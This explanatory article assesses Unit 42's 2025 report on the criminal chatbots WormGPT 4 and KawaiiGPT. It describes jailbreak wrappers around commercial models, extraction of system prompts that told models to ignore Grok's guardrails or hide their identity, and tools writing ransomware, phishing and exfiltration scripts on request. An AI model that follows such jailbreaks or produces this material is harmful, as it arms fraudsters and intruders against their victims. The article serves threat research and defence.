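# WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT: Unit 42's 2025 report on malicious language models

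## What did Unit 42 publish, and what is a malicious LLM?

WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT are AI chat tools whose makers offer them to people who want to break into computers or defraud others. Both answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, such as writing a fraudulent email. WormGPT 4 is sold by subscription, and KawaiiGPT is free. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the main report on them on 25 November 2025. That date, a Tuesday, appears on the Japanese edition, *AIのデュアルユースのジレンマ* (2025), and is consistent with CyberScoop's news story *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*, which describes the report as "published Tuesday". The English title is *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI: Malicious LLMs*, according to VOI's *Palo Alto Networks Reveals the Dangers of Dark LLMs*.

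Unit 42's main conclusion is that tools of this kind have removed some of the technical barriers to cybercrime. It argues that people with little skill can now run large campaigns, and that preparation that once took hours or days now takes minutes of typing requests. It calls the two tools "a new baseline for digital risk". Its evidence consists of samples of each tool's output, along with the tools' adverts and chat channels.

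Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the threats its researchers describe, and the report also advertises its products and services. It recommends the company's AI Security Assessment and incident response team near the top and again at the end, with telephone numbers for seven regions and countries, and says the company's products protect customers better. This is normal in the security industry and does not make the findings false, but it is a reason to trust the report's descriptions of what the tools produced more than the adjectives it uses.

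### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code in response to a request, or prompt. The companies behind the best-known models train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check each request and answer. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the training "alignment" and only the filters "guardrails". Unit 42 uses "guardrails" for both, and this report does the same for convenience.

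A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its guardrails should refuse, without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on data the maker chooses. A wrapper is a program with its own name and interface that passes each request to somebody else's model, often adding a jailbreak. A wrapper and a fine-tuned model can look identical to a customer, which causes much of the confusion about these products.

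Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access, and spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person or organisation. In business email compromise (BEC), the sender poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, typically to get an invoice paid. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Lateral movement is going from one compromised computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's system. A low-skill attacker, or "script kiddie" in older slang, wants to carry out such attacks but cannot write the tools or does not know the techniques.

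### Three ways to a model that does not refuse

Jailbreaking a mainstream model takes the fewest resources to set up. The maker needs an account with the model's owner and a prompt that works, plus a little code if the result is to be a product. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, examined 212 malicious services and public projects from 2023 and found that prompting an existing model, with no further training, was the main approach. They also collected 182 different jailbreak prompts. The maker must keep finding new gaps as the model's developer closes old ones. The maker also depends on the model staying available. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three of the services in the *Malla* study (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working.

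A maker can avoid that dependence by running an openly available model that has no guardrails. Developers publish many models for anyone to download. Some never had guardrails, and other users have removed them from others. The maker then needs only a computer that can run the model, though Cisco Talos points out that this is a real limit, because larger models generally give better results and need more hardware. Uncensored models are not in short supply. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 models on the hosting site Hugging Face descend from one another and from known training data, and identified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each.

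Those download figures do not measure criminal use. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that came without moderation, and people download such models for all sorts of ordinary work. The same study's findings from underground forums are more relevant here. Experienced users there teach newcomers to build their own substitutes for paid products like WormGPT.

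Fine-tuning a model on criminal material is the most demanding route, because the maker must gather a large body of suitable data, pay for computing power and know how to train a model. The result might be a model that contains more information about attacks than the original, which neither of the other two routes can provide. Sancho and Ciancaglini, two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, judged in 2023 that even a dedicated team would need months to develop one customised model. They therefore thought it very unlikely that four products with names like FraudGPT and DarkBARD, which a single Telegram channel advertised within days of each other that July, were separate custom models. They guessed that the products were wrappers that passed jailbroken requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Months may be too high an estimate today, because newer methods adjust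 only a small part of a model and need far less computing power, but makers still have to gather the data.

A seller can also deliver nothing. When Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT, the seller provided a login that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a way around the login page. Other would-be customers reported the same thing.

### Unit 42's definition, and the dual-use argument

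Unit 42 defines malicious LLMs as models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes". It says they differ from mainstream models because their makers deliberately removed ethical constraints and safety filters during the original training or fine-tuning. It adds that sellers advertise features for crime: writing phishing emails, writing malware that changes its form to escape detection, and automating reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. It says some of these tools are more than jailbroken versions of public models.

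Read strictly, this definition covers the fine-tuned model and some of the openly available ones, but not the wrapper, whose maker hasn't trained a model. Unit 42 introduces WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as "purpose-built models", but later concedes that it does not know how WormGPT 4 works and cannot confirm the claim that KawaiiGPT is a custom model. It therefore applies the label based on how the tools behave and how their sellers describe them. This use of the term is workable as long as readers don't infer that someone trained a criminal AI, since in practice a "malicious LLM" may be either a model or a service presented as one.

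The report's title refers to the idea of dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear physics and biotechnology are the usual examples, and Unit 42 adds language models because of two abilities. A model that writes fluent text suited to its context can help a defender respond to an incident faster or write a convincing fraudulent email. A model that writes and corrects code quickly can build tools for a company or an attacker. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the situation resembles that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two programs that security professionals use to test networks by attacking them and that criminals have also used.

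Unit 42 writes that often only the developer's intent and the absence of guardrails separate a harmless research tool from a dangerous one. That is hard to dispute, but it proves less about these two tools than Unit 42's title suggests. If so, a malicious LLM's abilities come from the ordinary model underneath, and the seller only removes the refusals. An attacker gains from that to the extent that the refusals were stopping them, or that the tool is easier to use than the alternatives. Every capable model is also dual-use, including those with the strictest guardrails, so dual use alone can't show that these products are especially dangerous.

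### The original WormGPT

The name WormGPT goes back to 2023. That March, a user with the handle "Last" announced on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy market in hacking tools, that the product was in development. It went on sale there on 28 June, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, and reached the more serious Russian-language forum Exploit two weeks later. The seller advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". Access cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000.

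The tool became well known in July, when the email security company SlashNext tried it and wrote about it in a post that also ran on Security Boulevard as *WormGPT* (2023). On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind the handle as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, in an article on Krebs on Security (2023). Morais talked freely to Krebs and said that about 200 customers had paid and that he had done only around a third of the work.

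By then WormGPT was already more restricted than advertised. Morais told Krebs that it now blocked several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking BEC as well. At the end of July, a post on the Telegram channel had defended the service as "uncensored, not blackhat" (that is, not criminal). Only days before that, "Last" had told a forum user that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

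Sancho and Ciancaglini date the original WormGPT's closure to 8 August, the day of Krebs's article, while Outpost24 dates it to the 9th. The seller blamed media attention. Outpost24 points out the order of events but doesn't quite say that the seller's loss of anonymity was the real reason, though that seems at least as likely as the seller's explanation. In a farewell note, the seller played the product down as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak or by running the same openly available model.

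The seller said that model was GPT-J 6B, which the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. It has six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and was small even by the standards of 2023. Later accounts mostly repeat the seller's claim, and nothing contradicts it. SlashNext wrote that the maker had "allegedly" trained WormGPT on a range of sources with an emphasis on malware, and that he kept the datasets confidential. Unit 42 repeats the allegation and adds exploit write-ups and phishing templates to the list, but then states as fact that this data trained the model in criminals' methods. No one outside the project has described seeing the data. Morais told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that its dataset was big.

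Outside evidence of what WormGPT could do is modest. SlashNext asked it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". SlashNext, which sells email protection, judged only this one email and did not compare it with what ChatGPT or a competent fraudster would have written. The evidence that the service existed is better. In July 2023 a customer published the interface through which the tool took requests, and because it required no password, anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who were sceptical about nearly every rival, thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model that had appeared on Hack Forums. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a late 2023 study of four crime forums, says the extent of WormGPT's use in actual attacks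 is unknown, and reports that some users on two of the forums believed the whole thing was a scam.

Some buyers may have paid someone other than "Last", who had warned in July 2023 that his project had no website and that anyone selling it outside his two official threads was a reseller or a scammer. The *Malla* researchers paid for access through a WormGPT website and never received it. They also traced $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses under the WormGPT name, with the last payment made on 12 September, five weeks after the project closed.

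Others have since used the WormGPT name. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two products that different sellers had advertised as WormGPT on another forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. He concluded that one ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and the other on Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Neither was the 2023 WormGPT, which was built on GPT-J, and Simonovich says "WormGPT" has become a brand name for uncensored models in general. Many of the uncensored models on crime forums are now sold under that name, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

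WormGPT 4 is called "WormGPT" on its website and "WormGPT 4" on its Telegram channel. Unit 42 uses the longer name to distinguish it from other sites claiming to be WormGPT. Unit 42 describes a resurgence of the brand and an evolution "from simple jailbroken models to commercialized, specialized tools". That second description doesn't fit well with the report's own history, in which the WormGPT of 2023 was already a fine-tuned model sold by subscription. Unit 42 also presents no evidence that the two products share a developer, code or a model, so the name is the only established link between them.

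Press coverage has sometimes confused WormGPT 4 with the original WormGPT. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* calls WormGPT 4 the successor to a model "discontinued in September 2025". The original closed in August 2023, and the adverts for WormGPT 4 began in September 2025.

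## How are the two tools sold, and what do they run on?

The sellers of WormGPT 4 began advertising it around 27 September 2025 on Telegram and underground forums such as DarknetArmy. Customers reach it through its website or the Telegram channel. The website's front page has the slogan "Unleash Unrestricted AI Power", describes the tool as "your key to an AI without boundaries" and offers a free trial. Unit 42 found it priced there at $50 for a month, $110 for three months, $175 for a year and $220 for permanent access.

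A year of access costs the same as three and a half single months. Permanent access costs $220, which is less than five single months and only $45 more than a year. A one-time fee that low makes most sense if the seller has very small running costs or doesn't expect to be in business for long. If the seller were paying the normal rate for every request to a commercial model, a busy customer with permanent access would eventually cost more than $220. This is only an inference from the prices, which the seller may simply have set badly.

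The website also offers the full source code. Unit 42 treats this as a sign of a ready business model but doesn't specify what the code contains. If WormGPT 4 is a wrapper, the code would be an interface and a jailbreak prompt, and the buyer would still need somebody else's model to run it.

The Telegram channel's 571 subscribers don't establish the "dedicated and active user base" that Unit 42 infers from them. Anyone can join such a channel without paying, and its audience probably includes rival sellers, journalists, security researchers and curious people. Customers who pay through the website don't need to join. The number of paying customers could therefore be far below 571 or somewhat above it. For comparison, Simonovich found about 7,500 members in the channel of one of the earlier products called WormGPT.

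A much larger figure appeared in February 2026, when a user of the crime forum BreachForums posted what they said was the complete user database of a WormGPT website. According to the security company SOCRadar, it held email addresses, payment data and subscription records for over 19,000 users. The site's operators have not confirmed the leak, but Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* cites a report from the news site Cybernews that a sample looked like real user records. It isn't clear that this website sold WormGPT 4. Rankiteo's *AI hacking platform WormGPT has user data leaked, attackers claim* lists the same $50 and $220 prices for the leaked service, but those figures may come from Unit 42's report rather than the leak.

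### KawaiiGPT's free distribution

KawaiiGPT is free. Its author publishes it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Unit 42 first identified it in July 2025, and it had reached version 2.5 by the time of the report. Users type their requests into a text window. Unit 42's researchers often had the program running in under five minutes on most versions of the Linux operating system.

KawaiiGPT's marketing relies on a cute persona. "Kawaii" is Japanese for cute, and the project's webpage, in pink neon on a dark background, introduces the tool as "Your Sadistic Cyber Pentesting Waifu". A waifu is a fictional female character whom a fan adores, and pentesting (penetration testing) means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The program often prints "Owo! okay! here you go..." before it produces the harmful material. Unit 42 thinks the casual language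 is meant to disguise malicious intent, but it may equally be a joke that helps a hobby project stand out.

In a weekly update on Telegram, the author claimed more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. Nobody outside the project has checked these figures. Unit 42 counted 180 members in the project's Telegram channel in early November 2025 and described people there sharing tips and requesting features. The 500 are people who signed up to use the program, but CyberScoop described them as "a dedicated community of around 500 developers" who update and tweak it, which Unit 42 did not report.

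The weekly update also covered running costs and mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude", which are commercial models from xAI and Anthropic. A program that ran entirely on its users' own computers would cost its author little to operate, and the author would find it hard to count weekly users. The running costs and the user count therefore suggest that requests pass through a service run by someone other than the user.

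### What KawaiiGPT runs on

KawaiiGPT's promoters present it as a custom-built model, not a jailbroken version of a public one. Unit 42 repeats the claim, adding "whether true or not", and discusses only why the claim appeals to users. Other evidence suggests the claim is false. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025, calls KawaiiGPT an API wrapper that relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 are Chinese models that anyone can download, while Google offers Gemini only on its own computers.

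Ciancaglini and Sancho don't explain how they know this. They may have read it in the project's README, the introductory text on a GitHub page, since the same three names appear in copies of it. Two of these copies are informative, but neither comes from the author's own GitHub account, so both need to be read with caution.

One is Kawaii-GPT-ai's *KawaiiGPT*, whose disclaimer states that the tool uses "a prepared model, not a fine-tuned model" and that every model in it works through prompt injection, by which it means a jailbreak. This clearly contradicts the claim that the tool runs on a custom model. However, Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, from April 2026, lists this account among those that distributed malware. The criminals behind it had been imitating more than 25 software brands since February, including KawaiiGPT and WormGPT. People who downloaded the fake tools got a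 program that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. KawaiiGPT's real author probably wrote the disclaimer, since a malware distributor would want to copy the genuine README closely to make the fake convincing, but its appearance on this page doesn't prove that.

The other copy, MarCmcbri1982's *KawaiiGPT*, describes a newer version of the program than the original releases and credits a developer whose handle nearly matches the one on the Telegram update. It calls KawaiiGPT "a jailbreak wrapper" and states that it contains no fine-tuned or custom models. According to this copy, requests also pass through Pollinations, a free third-party gateway to the models, so users need neither an account nor an API key (the code that normally identifies a paying customer). This page also calls for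 caution, because its list of files includes one named after inpainting, a technique for filling in missing parts of an image, and another for managing graphics processors. A program that forwards text to a remote model has no obvious use for either, and whoever made the page may have adapted it from an unrelated project.

The evidence that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper comes from two unofficial copies, one statement from researchers who may have relied on the same text, and the author's remarks about costs and commercial models. None of these is strong alone, but they all support the same conclusion, and the only evidence against it is an advertising claim. The role of Pollinations is less certain because the second copy is the only evidence for it.

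Unit 42 also credits the tool's popularity to an "open-source, community-driven approach". Open-source software normally comes with readable code and permission to change and share it. KawaiiGPT's author obfuscated the code, or scrambled it to make it hard to read. In the first copy, a first-person passage defends this as a way to stop others from renaming and selling the tool, and angrily denies that the program contains a virus. It also sensibly warns readers not to run versions from anyone else. The second copy describes the current version as "fully open source" but prohibits users from modifying it. SourcePulse's *KawaiiGPT*, an entry in a directory of software projects, also points out this contradiction. A free program that users can't easily read and aren't allowed to change isn't open source in the usual sense, and it would be hard for 500 developers to tweak.

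### What WormGPT 4 runs on

WormGPT 4's makers neither confirm nor deny that they trained a model. Unit 42's report describes no attempt to make the tool reveal its underlying model, although Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, had shown in June 2025 how a researcher could try to do this.

He got access to the two earlier WormGPT products, both Telegram chatbots, and used jailbreaks to try to extract their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The first chatbot's replies indicated that it ran on Grok, and a few days later he obtained a system prompt with instructions to ignore Grok's guardrails. When he checked again after a few more days, the seller had replaced the prompt with one that included instructions not to reveal it. The second chatbot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral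 model". It also contained technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as the use of two "experts" (specialised parts of the network) for each piece of text.

The leaked prompts are the best part of this evidence, because a seller has no reason to name Mixtral in secret instructions unless the product uses it. The technical details count for less than Simonovich suggests, since chatbots often answer wrongly when asked what they are and cannot directly inspect their own design. He also suggests that the seller had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal data, but there is no comparable evidence for this.

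Nobody has published direct evidence of what WormGPT 4 runs on. It is most likely a wrapper around another model, because nearly every similar product that someone has examined turned out to be one. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, counts "WormGPT v4" among opportunistic copycats and describes the modern variants as often being basic wrappers around models like Grok or Mixtral. However, it presents no test of WormGPT 4, and the two models it names are the ones that Simonovich found in different sellers' products.

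### Xanthorox, and what it means to depend on a host

The best-documented case is Xanthorox. Its developer announced the chatbot in October 2024 and began advertising it openly on darknet forums in February 2025. It costs $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with more features. The developer claimed to have built the models and to run them on dedicated servers, without relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

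Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested those claims in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked for the system prompt and got it. Much of it was a jailbreak, along with instructions to play a flirtatious woman. The jailbreak was strange, because someone who controls a model has much less need to jailbreak it. As far as they could tell, the fine-tuning also served only to remove refusals and reinforce the personality. When they asked what the underlying model was, the answer was repeatedly Gemini Pro. They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its rules. Google's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's output, because Google can see who uses its models.

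When Google or xAI releases a better model, a wrapper's maker can offer better answers without doing any research or training. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no genuinely homegrown criminal models on the market at the end of 2025. They say this is because it is far cheaper to exploit the billions of dollars that legitimate companies have already spent than to build a model from scratch.

But the host of a wrapper's underlying model also has power over the product. Sancho and colleagues think this explains some of Xanthorox's weaknesses. For example, it could not browse the internet, and they suggest that its developer left browsing out because Google might have noticed visits to malicious websites. A host can also close the account. Ciancaglini and Sancho call this "effectively a kill switch" in the related case of malware that queries a commercial model while running on a victim's computer.

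Losing access is less final for a chatbot seller, who can open another account or change models, and customers may not notice. In its statement, Google confirmed the misuse but did not say it had cut Xanthorox off, and Rapid7 was still showing Xanthorox's price list in June 2026. Replacement accounts are also cheap. *Weaponized AI*, a 2026 survey of underground forums by the security company Trellix, describes an automated buyer that paid between $0.50 and $35 for each stolen login session for Anthropic's Claude, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance was left. Requests sent through a stolen session appear to come from a legitimate customer.

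If a seller runs an openly available model, the model's owner can't cut off access, though a separate hosting company still could. Mixtral is openly available, so Mistral AI may have been unable to shut down the second of Simonovich's two products. Trellix also found a seller offering an attack-planning tool called APEX AI as software for customers to run on their own machines, where no AI company could ban them. But Sancho and colleagues judged in 2025 that models criminals can run locally were still worse than what the big providers offer. That judgment will become less accurate as downloadable models improve.

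### Unit 42's recommendations

Unit 42 ends its report with demands on AI developers, governments and researchers. It says developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, should align them robustly and test them against hostile users before release. It also argues that KawaiiGPT "proves that open-source availability must be paired with inherent safety mechanisms".

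If the evidence about KawaiiGPT's models is right, the part that Unit 42 calls open source is a small program that forwards requests, and it contains no model to make safe. The models that receive the requests already have guardrails, which is why the tool needs jailbreaks, and one of them, Gemini, isn't openly available. KawaiiGPT does show that known jailbreaks can get past those guardrails, and that a gateway may let anonymous people try them for free. This is a reason to make models more resistant, because the tool would be useless for crime if the jailbreaks it supplies didn't work. But it is mainly a reason for hosted services to identify customers, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts quickly. Gateways need these controls as much as the companies that build the models do, because a model's owner may see only the gateway's traffic and not the person behind a request.

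The thousands of uncensored models that people already share on Hugging Face are a separate reason to build safeguards into open models. But many of them are ordinary models whose guardrails other users have removed, which shows the difficulty with "inherent" safety mechanisms. If hosts became stricter, some criminals would switch to these uncensored models. That would still be a gain, though perhaps a temporary one, because such models have generally been weaker or harder to run.

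Unit 42 thinks governments should develop standards and frameworks that address the spread of malicious models and promote good practice such as regular security audits. This recommendation is too vague to test properly. Anonymous sellers on Telegram will not submit to an audit, so any standard would have to bind the legitimate companies whose models they use. A rule against training malicious models would miss wrappers, which seem to be most of the market. Banning jailbreaking tools would cover wrappers, but it would also cover the software that researchers use to find weaknesses in guardrails, and both copies of the KawaiiGPT README describe the tool as that kind of software.

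Finally, researchers should work together across borders against the services that sellers use to make money from these tools. This suits WormGPT 4, which has prices, a website and a sales channel that others could disrupt, but it matters little for KawaiiGPT, which has no sales. The history of WormGPT is also discouraging, because the first seller's exit in 2023 left a famous name for others to use. It may be more useful for researchers to identify the underlying model and tell its owner, as Sancho and colleagues did with Google. This works on both free and paid wrappers, but Unit 42 doesn't mention it.

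### The tools in 2026 and their successors

Both names were still in circulation in June 2026, when Rapid7 reproduced a WormGPT price list but warned that takedowns, fraud and rebranding change prices in this market quickly. Rapid7 found little evidence that KawaiiGPT offers anything beyond basic generative AI functions, but considers it sociologically important because a free tool makes AI-assisted crime look easy and low-risk to beginners. The fake downloads that Trend Micro found two months earlier suggest that beginners were searching for both tools and faced more risk than was apparent.

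Newer services have followed the same pattern. Kriminal, a subscription chatbot advertised as having "no filters, no guardrails", has five public price tiers and shows up in Google searches. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the research group ThreatDown had traced it to a jailbroken Grok. A month later, Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* described another uncensored service, Luciferus. Markovic (2026) says in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that Luciferus can generate malware.

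MessiahGPT's operator makes the boldest claims of the group. He or she advertises it on BreachForums with 50 free requests, no registration and paid plans from $8 a month, less than a sixth of WormGPT 4's monthly price. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) brought it to wider notice on 17 August. The operator claims to have trained the model from scratch on dark web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered internet text, with no ethical constraints at any stage. Trellix states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbreak of an existing commercial model, but then concedes that outsiders can't verify the technical claims. There is reason to doubt them, because training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, plans at $8 a month would take a long time to cover the cost, and Xanthorox's developer made much the same claim while using Google's models.

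## What did the tools produce when Unit 42 tested them?

Unit 42 published six samples of the tools' output, two from WormGPT 4 and four from KawaiiGPT. Each is a single answer to a typed request, shown in a screenshot.

| Tool | Output | What it does | Unit 42's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT 4 | PowerShell script | Encrypts PDF files on a Windows computer, with an optional part for exfiltration | "functional", "rudimentary" |
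| WormGPT 4 | Ransom note | Sets a 72-hour deadline, after which the price doubles | "designed to maximize fear and compliance" |
| KawaiiGPT | Phishing email | Poses as a bank and links to a fake verification page | "professional-looking" |
| KawaiiGPT | Python script | Logs in to another Linux computer and runs commands there | "functional blueprint", "rudimentary" |
| KawaiiGPT | Python script | Finds saved emails on a Windows computer and sends them to the attacker | "functional blueprint", "simple and rudimentary" |
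| KawaiiGPT | Ransom note | Sets a 72-hour deadline and explains how to pay in bitcoin | "threatening" |

Writing a ransom note is the only task that both tools did. Unit 42 shows no ransomware script from KawaiiGPT and no lateral-movement script from WormGPT 4. It still suggests that KawaiiGPT's attack code may be less complex than "the more optimized PowerShell scripts" from WormGPT 4. Readers can't check this comparison because Unit 42 shows only one of those PowerShell scripts, which does a different job from KawaiiGPT's code and is in a different language.

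Unit 42 also rates WormGPT 4 highly for phishing, saying that the tool can convincingly imitate a chief executive or trusted supplier and that such messages are far more likely to get past email filters and human readers. The report includes no phishing email from WormGPT 4 and describes no test of either claim.

### The ransomware script and the ransom notes

WormGPT 4's script is written in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. By default it searches the whole C: drive, though the user can choose another location or file type. It encrypts files with AES-256, a standard method that ordinary software uses to protect data. An optional part sends copies of data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going. Unit 42 sees this option as a sign that the tool is for "semi-professional, profit-driven" crime. But ransomware gangs commonly steal data before they encrypt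 it, so any model that has learned from security news could add such a feature.

Encrypting files is only one step of a ransomware attack. The attacker must also get into the network, keep security software from stopping the script, and have a reliable way to restore the files of victims who pay. The report doesn't discuss how well the script would help with these other steps.

Both ransom notes mention "military-grade encryption" and the 72 hours, which suggests that the models were reproducing a stock format. KawaiiGPT's note also tells victims how to buy bitcoin from an online exchange or a cash machine. Ransom notes are weak evidence of a tool's abilities, because a criminal can easily copy a real note. Yet Unit 42 concludes from KawaiiGPT's note that even novices can "deploy a complete ransomware operation" and concentrate on breaking in. Breaking in is often the hard part, and KawaiiGPT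 wrote no code that encrypts files in these tests.

### KawaiiGPT's email and scripts

KawaiiGPT's phishing email has the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information" and links to pages that collect card details and a date of birth. Unit 42 calls the email spear-phishing but describes nothing in it that is specific to a chosen recipient. The researchers asked for a message from a fake bank, and the sample link contains the words "fake bank", so a criminal would have to edit the email before using it.

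The lateral-movement script uses SSH (Secure Shell), the usual way for administrators to log in to one Linux computer from another. It logs in, opens a remote command line and runs whatever command the attacker supplies. Unit 42 says an attacker could then, for example, gain higher privileges, install a backdoor or collect files. The script does none of these by itself, and the attacker has to know which commands to give.

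The attacker also needs valid login details for the second computer, because the script "authenticates as a legitimate user", in Unit 42's words, rather than breaking in. The technique is old. *Remote Services* (2017), from the widely used catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes logging in to SSH and similar services with valid accounts. Anyone with the login details can get the same access through the SSH program that comes with almost every Linux system.

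Unit 42 accepts that the script adds no "hugely novel capabilities", but says it spares the attacker the need to understand SSH. That saves little effort, because a basic SSH login takes one command. Getting the login details is harder, and several of the defences MITRE recommends concern accounts: multi-factor authentication, different administrator passwords on each machine, and limits on who may log in remotely.

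KawaiiGPT's exfiltration script searches a Windows computer for emails saved as individual files, then uses Python's built-in mail library to send them to the attacker as email attachments. Unit 42 calls this "stealthy and effective" because the library is legitimate and the traffic looks normal. But Unit 42 also says a novice could add features to evade simple data loss prevention systems, which look for sensitive information leaving a network. This implies the original might not get past even a simple system.

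### "Functional" and "rudimentary"

Unit 42 uses both words for all three scripts. The words are compatible, since a very simple program can work, but "functional" could mean that the researchers ran the script and it did its job, or only that the code looked complete.

The report doesn't mention running any of the scripts. Under the heading "Immediate functionality", it says the exfiltration script loads the libraries it needs and defines the steps for finding, packaging and sending files, all of which a programmer can establish by reading the code. The screenshots of KawaiiGPT's scripts show only the beginning of each, so readers can't check the rest. WormGPT 4's output described its script as "fully functional", but chatbot output often includes this claim whether or not the code works.

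Unit 42's report calls WormGPT 4's script "functional" in the main text and "rudimentary" only in a picture caption. Information Security Media Group's *Hacking as a Prompt* repeated "functional", and Red Hot Cyber's *WormGPT 4* (2025) called the script "ready-to-use". Information Security Media Group also gave times, which it attributed to the sellers, of 30 seconds for the ransomware code and under a minute for the lateral-movement script. Unit 42 gives no timings and says only that the tools answered "instantly" or "quickly".

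### How the Malla study tested criminal services

In 2023, for their paper *Malla*, Lin and colleagues measured how well such tools work. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, found 14 services and obtained nine, paying for seven and getting two as free samples. The other 198 items in their sample were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people can set up a chatbot using an existing model.

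The researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' adverts and submitted each one to every service three times. They checked whether the code compiled, meaning a computer could process it without errors. They also ran it through VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus scanners, to see whether it was flagged. They tested the phishing emails with a readability formula and a spam filter.

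The services' results varied widely. About two thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to coding requests contained code that compiled, compared with 5% of XXXGPT's, and VirusTotal flagged none of EscapeGPT's compiled code. WolfGPT wrote a readable phishing email every time, and two thirds of its emails got past the spam filter, while no other service exceeded 27%. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the others, which gave the filter fewer suspicious words to find. Price was a poor guide to quality, as BadGPT cost $120 a month but did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

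Code that compiles may still be useless. Two security professionals reviewed 30 code samples that had compiled and escaped detection, and found that four were not malicious. The researchers also asked the nine services to write programs that exploit two documented weaknesses in VICIdial, a call-centre system, and tested the programs on a real installation. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the weakness or fetched a web page about it. Some services did better against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program for teaching security, where seven of 39 attempts succeeded.

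The researchers recruited 83 people in the United States to judge the phishing material. They correctly identified 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants were generally suspicious, labeling almost four in ten genuine emails as phishing. They also saw no sender addresses or links, which people normally use to spot a fake. Even so, the services' emails were no more convincing than the older ones.

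About three quarters of the services' emails contained urgent demands for personal information, compared with only 30% of the older ones, and participants often gave that urgency as their reason for distrust. KawaiiGPT's "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information" email follows the same pattern. Unit 42 is right that good grammar removes one warning sign, but the urgency of this email is another. A criminal could ask the tool for a less obvious approach.

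Lin and colleagues found no custom criminal model behind any of the nine services. Six ran on OpenAI's models, and FreedomGPT used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak prompts. Of the 198 chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5.

In some cases the researchers identified the model by reading a service's source code or watching its network traffic. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the names of both GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak called "gpt-evil". The researchers also trained a program to recognise six candidate models from their answers. It had precision and recall of 0.87 in testing, but it could not identify any model outside those six.

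*Malla*'s scores are out of date because current models write far better code than those of 2023. The failures against VICIdial therefore don't mean that WormGPT 4 would fail at the same task. The study is more useful as an example of a proper test.

### What the screenshots leave out

The six samples show that both tools answer requests that mainstream models are supposed to refuse. They are weak evidence of reliability, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many requests it made or how often the tools refused or produced broken code. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one good result may not be typical. The security company Netskope measured how reliably LLMs could write scripts that detect the simulated computers analysts use to study malware, and found the success rate too low for practical use.

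Unit 42 also didn't compare either tool with a mainstream model. It could have put the same requests to ordinary chatbots, with and without a jailbreak, to find out what a criminal gains from either tool. A mainstream model might well write the lateral-movement script without a jailbreak, since administrators routinely automate SSH logins.

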